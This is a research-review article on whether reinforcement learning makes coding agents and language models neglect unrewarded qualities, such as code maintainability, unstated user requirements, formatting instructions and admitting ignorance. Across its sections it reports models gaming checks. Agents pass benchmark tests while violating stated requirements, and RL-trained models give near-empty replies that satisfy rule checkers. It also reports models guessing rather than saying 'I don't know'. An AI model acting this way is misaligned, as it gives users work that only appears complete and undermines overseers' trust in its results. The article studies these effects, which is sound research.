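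The odds that only the human-code attempt succeeded were 1.83 times as high when the rewrite had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version would have raised an error. The complexity and length of the rewritten code didn't predict which attempt would succeed, which makes erosion and verbosity look less important than the comparison with human projects suggests.

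The existing tests didn't cover this small difference, so the rewrite counted as equivalent, but it could cause trouble for the next person to work with the code. Similarly, in METR's string-cutting task, the agent's function began with three checks on the types of its inputs, while the human's had none. Such checks resemble the defensive code that a reward for passing tests might encourage.

But when Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to trace individual failures, it connected only about a fifth of them to the changed checks and error handling. The comparison is also flawed, because the programmers who wrote the benchmarks' tests had the human code in front of them. An agent's function might treat a bad input differently but just as sensibly, and still fail those tests. If a model had memorised the official fix, that fix would also fit the human code better. Part of the drop could therefore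 come from this mismatch rather than from code that is harder to maintain.

### What happened in real projects

Agents look better in records from real projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents and 4,027 from humans, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The table shows how many pull requests each project accepted and how often someone later appeared to undo them.

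| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from humans on reverts, and in opposite directions. The agents' changes were less likely than human changes to contain a suspicious security pattern (2.9% against 4.6%), mainly because they included fewer passwords and other credentials. Some agents also did better than people on the small detail of explaining code in comments, which the typical change from Copilot, Claude Code or Cursor did and the typical human change did not.

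This doesn't cancel out the controlled studies. People chose which jobs to give to which agent, and they may have kept the awkward ones for themselves. Reviewers had filtered out the worst work before the 90 days began. Kraishan identified reverts by checking the file that each pull request changed most for later commits with messages that read like reverts, so some of those commits may have undone other changes.

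Reverting is also a drastic step. A team would be unlikely to revert a working settings page just because its Save button gives no feedback. Smaller problems can prompt a later fix, and in Barnett's study agents' changes needed later fixes more often than human changes did. The two findings are compatible if agents' work tends to need small repairs but rarely needs removing.

The share of pull requests merged is harder to interpret because it depends on trust as well as quality. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were still uncertain. They also wanted to know who took responsibility for the code. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for AI and human work. METR's maintainers didn't know which changes were AI-written, so distrust of AI can't easily explain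 the gap METR found.

### Stronger models usually write cleaner code

If training for task completion were steadily making everything else worse, newer models' code should be accepted less often, or acceptance should at least improve more slowly than test scores. METR found that acceptance improved about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but described this as weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the trend was reversed.

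Overall acceptance hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection did. Many submissions went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on code quality, which is what we would expect if training for task completion made models neglect details. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5, from the same period, was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. So the ability to pass more tests doesn't by itself explain poor quality, and some difference between the companies had a sizeable effect.

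Kadam found a similar pattern in thirteen current models, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, whose scores on recent programming contests ranged from about 22% to 70%. Nobody had asked the models for tidy code, but those with higher contest scores tended to have far fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect straight line). They also tended to score higher on two tests of whether code was both working and secure (correlations of 0.95 and 0.97).

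Speed was the exception, as contest scores barely correlated with how efficient the models' code was (0.22 and 0.15 on two measures). But on two benchmarks that explicitly ask an agent to make existing software faster, results correlated strongly with general ability (0.95 and 0.98). Strong models apparently can write faster code, and do so when asked. Of all Kadam's results, this one looks most like models neglecting something that nobody requested.

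Correlations across such a wide range can hide changes from one version of a model to the next. In the figures from Orlanski and colleagues, erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5. Over three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7, it rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and verbosity rose too. Those increases are small compared with the variation between problems, but they aren't improvements.

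The size of the remaining shortfall also depends heavily on the measure. Kadam puts the quality penalty on FrontierCode at 1.25 to 7.59 points, which seems modest next to METR's 24, although the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. The gap is much larger for security. On a benchmark of realistic repository work, current frontier models wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

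We can't tell from these gaps what caused them. A reviewer who wants good documentation as well as working code will accept less than a test suite that checks only whether the code works, whoever wrote it. METR would probably have found some gap even with a model that had never been through RL. Companies probably give their strongest models the most RL, and if so, Kadam's result is some evidence against the idea that RL degrades whatever it doesn't reward. But RL isn't the only difference between those models, and the companies may have rewarded clean code directly.

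## Do agents supply what users expect but do not say?

Maintainers judge code partly by standards that an outsider may not know, so some of the faults they find aren't lapses of common sense. A fairer test would use unstated requirements that common sense would suggest. Several recent benchmarks try to do this, and a few also compare the same model's performance with and without the requirements stated.

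### Why people leave requirements out

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation normally give as much information as the listener needs and no more. He called this the maxim of quantity. Someone who asks for a settings page doesn't add that the text should be readable, and adding it would suggest to the developer that something was wrong with the text on the other pages.

Product research has a similar idea. In the 1980s, Noriaki Kano described "must-be" features, which customers take for granted. A clean hotel room doesn't delight anybody, but a dirty one makes guests very unhappy. Customers rarely mention such features, so asking them what they want may not reveal these features. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly notes that a software requirement that seems obvious may stay unstated until a program violates it.

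Kano also described features that customers enjoy but don't miss when they are absent. Small details include both kinds. A confirmation after saving is probably a must-be feature, and therefore an implicit requirement. An animation that matches the rest of the app may only be a pleasant extra, and an agent that leaves it out hasn't necessarily failed.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Grice's and Kano's ideas to coding tasks. Leaving something out is harmless when the writer and reader share background knowledge, but otherwise the reader may be unable to tell what the writer wanted.

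Even a careful agent can't infer some wishes, such as a particular reader's wish for only short books. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026) tested agents that recommend books. They succeeded 97.5% of the time when the user volunteered every constraint, but only 28.3% of the time when they had to ask about them. The gap therefore measures skill at asking questions.

Asking users questions doesn't reliably uncover small details either. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), language models interviewed users about implicit requirements. With ordinary prompts, the models uncovered almost none of the requirements about style (a score below 0.01). A system with a structured guide to what to ask scored 0.55.

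### The same model, told and not told

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers the cleanest comparison, though it uses older models. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the 20 requirements for its job. By varying which ten, the researchers could measure how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met each requirement with and without being told.

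Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This happened in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but in only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Yang and colleagues think models learned common format habits in post-training. Many small details in software also apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a list is empty or an address is invalid.

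Writing every expectation into the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the prompts got longer. Newer models may handle long lists better.

In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 50 websites. For each site, a language model wrote a full specification and then condensed it into a short, vague request. One request was for a shopping site with "a product list, shopping cart, and user system". The full specification also covered details such as what should happen when a product is out of stock. An automated tester then used each finished site in a browser and checked it against the specification.

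Agents that started from the vague request got two more rounds, each with feedback on what had failed. These are the shares of tests passed, weighted by difficulty, for four of the six models in the comparison:

| Model | Full specification, one round | Vague request, first round | Vague request, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 88.1% |
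| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 70.1% |
| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 76.6% |

In the first round, these models scored between 9 and 18 points lower with a vague request than with the full specification, but they missed a lot even with the specification. GPT-5.4 fell 50.3 points short of a perfect score with the vague request and 31.9 points short with the specification, so having the details in writing removed a little over a third of its shortfall. For GLM-5, it removed only about a sixth.

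Even the 9 to 18 points overstate how badly the agents infer what users leave unsaid, because the shopping site's specification asked for a "waterfall" layout for products, which nobody could deduce from the request.

The feedback rounds show that the models could build what they had left out. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue, it passed every test by the eighth round. But feedback that names a fault also states the missing requirement, so these results don't show whether the models would meet such requirements without being told.

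After three rounds, every model was best at including the right elements on the page and worst at handling unusual cases, such as showing an error message when someone orders more than the shop has in stock. Seed 2.0 Pro running in Claude Code scored 71.0% on the former and 45.9% on the latter. The benchmark is less informative about appearance, because the people who checked the automated tester's verdicts were told to ignore differences in colour, spacing and the exact wording of labels. A page that mixed "E-mail" with "Email Address" could therefore have passed.

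### Hidden requirements in games

*OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and coding tool by having each build 180 browser games. Each game had six public requirements that followed from the description given to the agent, and four hidden ones that a developer could infer from it.

In one game, players can destroy walls, and the description says that enemies then change their routes. A public requirement was that enemies use the new opening. A hidden requirement was that rerouting still works when several walls fall in succession, or when a wall falls while an enemy is already following an old route.

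| Model | Public requirements met | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.1% | 47.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| All 11 combinations | 33.2% | 32.5% |

The overall averages in the hidden and public columns are nearly equal. If agents did only what the description asked for, the hidden average should be far lower. One likely reason it isn't is that good code for the stated rule often covers the unstated case too. For example, sound route-finding code for one wall needs little more to handle several.

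This comparison is weaker than the one with prompts because the hidden requirements are different requirements from the stated ones, so they might have been easier or harder to meet even if the agents had seen them. They also mostly concern how the game's systems interact, which matters more than a small detail usually does.

The closest match to a silent Save button is the category for feedback and "game feel", which covers the sights and sounds that respond to a player's actions. Agents met 28.1% of its requirements, compared with 37.8% for core rules. They did badly even when the description covered the feedback requirements, meeting only 26.3% of these public ones.

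All of these percentages are probably too low. GPT-6 Astra judged the games by reading their code. A fifth of the games were missing or had code that it thought wouldn't run, and it gave these zero on every requirement. When people tried a sample of the games, they judged 75.9% of the requirements satisfied, while Astra passed 46.9% of the same requirements. Astra also judged its own games, so its place at the top of the table may partly reflect bias.

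### Checking before acting

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on a simulated iPhone. The agent received a short request and could inspect or change apps and settings, but couldn't ask the user anything. The 205 scenarios fell into four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Example of an unstated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Let emergency contacts through when silencing the phone |
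| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Don't delete old files that have no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Remove internal comments before forwarding emails to a supplier |
| Accessibility | 33 | Use larger text for someone with poor eyesight |

Some of these scenarios are much more serious than small details, but one about accessibility is closer to a small detail. A user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but the phone sends different sound to each ear and its balance is set heavily to the right. A considerate helper would also combine the two channels, centre the balance, and press play again, because combining the channels pauses the podcast.

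GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the score excludes scenarios that all of them passed. The benchmark also has no version in which the user states the requirement, so it doesn't test whether an agent that forgot to restart the podcast would have remembered if the user had asked for balanced sound.

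In 156 partly successful attempts, a recurring problem was that the agent acted without first checking the relevant settings. The step limit probably doesn't explain this, since agents could take 50 steps by default and one run that handled the AirPods properly took eight.

### Missed or skipped?

When an agent leaves out a confirmation message, the finished page doesn't show whether the agent never thought of the message or thought of it but didn't add it.

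An audit by Yao and colleagues suggests that AI models sometimes pass a coding benchmark's tests while violating the task's requirements. The audit covered 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. An AI auditor looked for requirements that each attempt might have violated and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second AI reviewer agreed that the task called for the behaviour being tested. By this measure, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) violated at least one requirement.

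To be fair to the agents, the audit sorted requirements by a simple rule:

- A requirement is explicit if the auditor can quote a passage of the task that states it. Every attempt that violates it fails.
- A requirement is necessary but implicit if the task doesn't state it and no more than half of the models skip it. An attempt that violates it also fails.
- A requirement is ambiguous if the task doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it. The audit then blames the task description and excuses the attempts.

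A model "skips" a requirement here if most of its passing attempts at the task violate it.

This rule could hide the neglect that the small-details claim describes. If every company's training taught its models to leave out the same obvious detail, the audit would classify the detail as ambiguous and not count the omission against any of them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that agents may recognise an implicit requirement but skip it because test-based rewards give no credit for it. They add that the software around an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes, which could cause the same omission without RL. They ran no experiment to separate these causes.

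In the two ambiguous cases described in detail, the agents' choices look sensible. One task involved an alert system that declares a service recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. When announcing a recovery after two checks, the reference solution reported a count of zero because it had already reset its counter, while all seven agents reported two. The task description didn't specify which number to report.

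The 34.4% also covers requirements that were stated. One task was to make a music server keep track of album artwork, and the instructions said that the database needed a new column to store the image paths. GPT-5.6 Sol never created the column, but its attempt passed because the only graded test checked whether the program had found a file called "cover.jpg".

The audit can't show that agents take less care over requirements the tests leave out, because it covered only attempts that had passed the tests. Any fault it found therefore had to be in something the tests didn't check. About half of the 8,862 attempts in the original pool had failed the tests, so agents often got the tested requirements wrong too.

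Stating a requirement at least shows whether the model can meet it. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), models had to decide how to respond to users' preferences, for example by asking a clarifying question. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable response 50.79% of the time by default and 94.40% when the prompt spelled out what a response had to contain. In many of its failures by default, the model made the right decision but left out some of the necessary content.

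The effect was smaller in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), where stating the requirements explicitly lowered the failure rate of eight models from 52% to 43%. A note about who would read the reply made no significant difference. The note might have helped more if the models could already tell what the reader needed and only lacked an incentive to provide it. However, the same lack of incentive could also have led them to disregard the note.

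### Two faults that people noticed

The two best-documented cases from everyday products do not settle the question. Every's *How I Polish Software That Agents Built* (2026), by a developer of the email app Cora, describes the first. When the developer clicked an email in the middle of the screen, its card slid in from the top instead of opening where the developer had clicked. The agent's work had passed every automated check, and the agents that reviewed it had nothing left to flag. When the developer pointed out the problem, the agent fixed it.

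This is very close to the kind of small detail the claim is about. But it is one animation, and Every doesn't compare it with a human programmer's first attempt or with the same model before RL. The developer also thinks agents still struggle with animation. An agent that reads code but never watches the card move could easily get this wrong, whatever its training rewarded. Every also has some interest in the story, since the article describes the company's own polishing tool.

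The second case is the text box on Anthropic's website. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, describes typing "How can I" and losing the first two words. The box appeared before the page had loaded the user's subscription details. When those details arrived about a second later, the box reset and erased whatever the user had typed.

A text box that keeps what people type is a clear example of a must-be feature. Nobody would think to request it, and a test that filled in the box after the page had loaded would miss the bug. But Orosz only assumed that AI had written this part of the site, and human programmers also produce timing bugs like this.

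Both cases also became public because somebody noticed a fault and wrote about it. People rarely write about an animation that opens in the right place, so we can't tell from such stories how often agents get these details right.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Stronger models generally meet more of the requirements that users leave unstated. In the study of prompts, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But when Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

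The results on the simulated iPhone are more erratic. GPT-4.1 passed 18.5% of scenarios, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter infer that what a company emphasises in training may matter more than a model's general ability. However, they revised the scenarios until a current model failed, and they used GPT-5 models among others to do this, which could explain some of the pattern. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 passed 22.4%, compared with 27.3% for its general-purpose V3.1. That would support the argument against RL, but the margins of error overlap.

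The games provide the best evidence on recent models. Across the 11 combinations, models that met more public requirements also tended to meet more hidden ones, but ten extra points on the public score went with only about 6.5 extra points on the hidden score. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra hardly changes this. Claude Fable 5.1's hidden score was 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's but 6.5 points lower than its own public score, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly better on hidden requirements than on public ones. A user who switched to the stronger model would get a game with fewer omissions, but the remaining ones might be more noticeable because so much else worked.

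## Does reinforcement learning itself make unrewarded behaviour worse?

Several research groups have tested the same model before and after RL, the comparison needed to answer this question. They mostly used small open models and often measured behaviour that a program can score, such as whether an answer follows a formatting rule.

### Maths training and formatting rules

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found one of the plainer cases of harm. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems with extra instructions about the answer, such as using no commas or finishing with an exact phrase. A third of the problems have one instruction, a third have two and a third have three. A program checks whether the response follows each instruction, and a response complies fully only if it follows all of them.

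The researchers trained four small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 40,000 ordinary maths problems and rewarded correct final answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on maths benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but its full compliance on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 10.48%, although the reward did not penalise following instructions.

They also fine-tuned copies of the models on 18,000 worked solutions from a larger model, then applied RL to those copies. The table shows full compliance at each stage.

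| Model | Before | RL only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 9.52% | 7.86% | 7.86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 10.48% | 7.86% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 8.33% | 7.86% | 7.14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 7.85% | 8.09% | 8.57% |

Fine-tuning did more damage than RL to three of the four models.

With only 420 problems, some of these differences could be luck. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B before RL and 1.5 points after. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the model's 5.5-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The other three models complied on two, four and eight fewer problems after RL, and none of these drops exceeds one standard error. Across all four models, compliant responses fell from 189 to 152 out of 1,680, a drop of 2.2 points with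 a standard error of about 1. RL probably did some harm, but most of the evidence comes from one model, and this calculation ignores variation between training runs.

Commercial assistants usually go through fine-tuning before RL, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison. In those columns, adding RL changed compliance by between −0.7 and +0.5 points. But compliance may have had little room to fall further, because fine-tuning had already reduced it to about 8% and a response can satisfy some rules, such as a generous word limit, by accident.

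In another version of the experiment, the model received an extra 0.1 reward for putting its reasoning between special markers. With this addition, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance after RL was 14.52%, close to its level before RL. This is weak evidence that a small reward for tidiness restores tidiness, because the markers had nothing to do with the instructions in MathIF, the improvement over plain RL is less than two standard errors, and the two Qwen2.5-Math models didn't improve. Qwen2.5-7B's maths score also rose less than with plain RL, to 24.80%.

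### Losing track of an instruction

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the problem, because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. To test this, they applied RL to another small model with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward.

With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), compliance rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while maths accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a limit of 8,000, compliance fell to 14.29% and maths accuracy rose to 39.82%. The difference in compliance between the two limits is just under two standard errors. If it is real, the same reward can raise or lower compliance depending on how long the model may think.

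A second experiment suggests that models lose track of instructions they could follow while working on a hard problem. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

In a near-repeat on a newer model, reported in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found no loss of compliance on MathIF. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 maths problems. Correct answers on 290 MathIF problems rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while full compliance barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. They averaged results over 16 responses per problem, which reduces the effect of chance, but did only one training run per setting.

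Their other results are less reassuring. On IFEval, a general test of following checkable instructions, the average compliance rate rose by 6.5 points after maths training. But the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts complied fell by 9.8 points. The same pattern appeared with a second model and on a second benchmark. On prompts where it had complied only some of the time, the model moved towards always complying or always failing.

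For small details, this could mean that an occasional good habit disappears from some kinds of task even while the average improves. The habit would then be hard to restore with later RL. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models' outputs steadily became less varied in wording, logic and meaning as RLVR went on.

### RL forgets less than fine-tuning

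Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. If RL generally made models focus only on the rewarded task, we might expect it to cause a lot of forgetting. Two studies found that RL causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The RL reward was pass or fail. They measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks, which covered skills such as common sense, general knowledge, programming and following instructions (IFEval again). Because the results could depend on how hard they pushed the training, they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach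 between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones. The old skills stayed nearly constant under RL as the new one improved, but declined under fine-tuning, most sharply in the maths experiment.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the other two, on maths problems and on two sets of safety tests. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average drop on everything else, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

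| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | RL: gain | RL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
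| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both groups attribute the difference to the source of the training examples. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so it mostly does more of what it already did. Fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source, including habits unrelated to the task.

Shenfeld and colleagues make this precise with KL divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved:

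KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × log(new(y) / old(y))

Here old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of a response y before and after training, and the sum covers every possible response. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends up at the always-passing behaviour with the smallest KL divergence from the original behaviour.

Suppose half of a model's settings pages pass their tests, and a fifth of both the passing and the failing pages show a confirmation message. The model could learn to always pass by producing only the kinds of page that already passed, in the same proportions. A fifth would still show the message, and the KL divergence from the original model would be log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the model also dropped the message, the divergence would be log(1/0.4), or 0.92. The solution closest to the original model therefore leaves the message as common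 as it was, so the neglect is harmless. Real training may not reach this solution, though, and the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues show how an uncommon message could still become rarer.

The evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting is good but not conclusive. In a toy experiment with images of digits, the divergence between the old and new models (calculated the other way round, as KL(old ‖ new)) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models it explained 71%. Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold in their own experiments. They do agree that training on a model's own attempts matters. When they fine-tuned a model on attempts it generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

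These results don't rule out harm from RL. When Llama was trained on instruction following, it still lost 3.4 points on other tasks with RL, compared with 27.8 with fine-tuning. A gain on one test can also offset a loss on another in the average. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can do something when asked, so a model could keep the same score on a programming test and still stop adding confirmation messages that nobody requested.

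### Saying "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is an unrewarded behaviour that RL can be expected to suppress. If the grader rewards only correct answers, guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced willingness to admit ignorance as part of the "RLVR tax", its term for side effects that also include overconfidence, weaker instruction following and greater exposure to attacks.

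Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 factual questions without a usable answer. A related model trained with RL left only 103, and its accuracy on the questions that all the versions had attempted was slightly lower, at 10.0% against 12.5%. A third model, which had learned to reason from fine-tuning alone, left 102 questions without a usable answer, so the comparison is not strong evidence that RL caused the drop.

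Results were better for the larger DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1, which had RL for reasoning, left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. It was also more accurate on the shared questions (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Tu and colleagues conclude that the tax is "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". Their discussion of instruction following cites Fu and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

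### When the reward competes with everything else

RL can do far more damage when the rewarded behaviour interferes with the unrewarded one. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse of MathIF. The reward covered only checkable rules about the form of a response, not whether the response answered the question.

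Across five configurations, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training raised the average score for following the rules from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. The average quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in every configuration. One model's average response also shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Kadam notes that AI judges tend to favour longer text, so the ratings may exaggerate the loss in quality.

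However, the decline probably isn't just a quirk of the judge, because some responses hardly answer the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model that Yoon and colleagues tested but didn't train, gave a substantial explanation in response to a request with no added rule. When the same request came with a rule that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full marks for following the rule.

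Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already followed the rules, so the difficulty of the rules doesn't fully explain the drop. The likely reason is that short, empty responses satisfy many rules more reliably, so training pushed quality down rather than merely neglecting it.

The same pattern appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after RL. They mixed rule-following tasks with other kinds of training, which is closer to how companies train their assistants. In all three pairs, the version after RL followed more rules but gave worse answers. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from Yoon and colleagues' training setup, although the RL in OLMo 3 covered several tasks at once.

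Training on instructions has also improved an unrewarded skill. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes RL on a 7-billion-parameter model using only instruction-following prompts, with another model scoring each response against a checklist. The model's score on a maths benchmark rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. When Wei and colleagues used rules checked by a program instead, their models began to skip the working and open with an answer, and became less likely to solve competition problems, even in 32 attempts. The results may differ because a checklist that covers the substance of a response makes it harder for empty responses to score well, but the two studies also used different models and data.

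### Getting the lost behaviour back

Further RL can repair at least some of the damage. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) took reasoning models that followed instructions poorly and trained them with RL on prompts containing up to five requirements each. Programs checked requirements such as a file format, and a small scoring model scored vaguer ones, such as imitating an author's style. The scoring model's training examples came from comparing responses to the same prompt with and without a given requirement. To protect the models' other skills, the researchers mixed in about 6,400 maths and science problems.

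A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7. Its score on ComplexBench, which has requirements unlike those in training, rose from 55.2 to 60.7. Its average score on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, although its results on two maths competitions fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

Ren and colleagues also tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after each stage of training. Its ComplexBench score fell from 66.1 to 63.3 after fine-tuning to reason, then rose to 66.7 after RL. Its FollowBench score fell from 55.1 to 49.4 after fine-tuning and recovered only to 52.7 after RL. These results show that a model can learn to reason without permanently losing its ability to follow instructions. They don't show that RL can undo harm from earlier RL, because fine-tuning caused the loss on both benchmarks.

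Yoon and colleagues prevented the loss of answer quality during training instead, by adding a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned a reasonably high probability given the question alone. Answer quality stayed at 4.59, but the rule-following score rose only to 34.64. Some of the larger gain under the first reward apparently came from neglecting the question.

### Coding agents before and after RL

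Studies of coding agents paint a more favourable picture, at least of how the agents work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 attempts from the beginning of a training run with 420 from the end:

| Behaviour | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reads back a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
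| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |

Agents in *CodeMidas* (2026) also explored more during RL, and the number of different checks they ran after their last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. Both habits would look like greater care in a person. They also help an agent pass, so under the covariance argument they should grow during RL. RL doesn't always lead to more work, though. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the median attempt on one benchmark shrank from 150 steps to 98.

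*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comes closer to measuring overall quality. GPT-5 compared 30 pairs of attempts at the same tasks, one from before RL and one from after, and rated the later one better in 25. That result is very unlikely to be luck. But GPT-5 had the whole record of each attempt, so its ratings may simply reflect which agent fixed the bug.

Knowing that an assistant reread a file doesn't tell us whether the error message in it makes sense. We lack scores for the finished product before and after reinforcement learning, covering things such as documentation, consistent labels and helpful error messages. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 had measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

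### From formatting rules to a Save button

The models in the controlled experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and many were poor at following instructions to begin with. A company's best assistant is far larger and goes through much more RL, probably with a mixture of rewards that includes some for following instructions. The extra RL could make a side effect worse, but the rewards for following instructions could prevent it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models.

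Whether a model obeys an instruction to avoid commas is also a poor measure of whether it will add a confirmation message that nobody asked for. The comma instruction is arbitrary and goes against the model's usual way of writing, so the model has to keep it in mind until the end. With the confirmation message, there is no instruction to lose track of, so whether it appears depends on the model's habits and on whether the model thinks about the person using the page. Longer reasoning might make the model less likely to obey the comma instruction but more likely to include the confirmation message.

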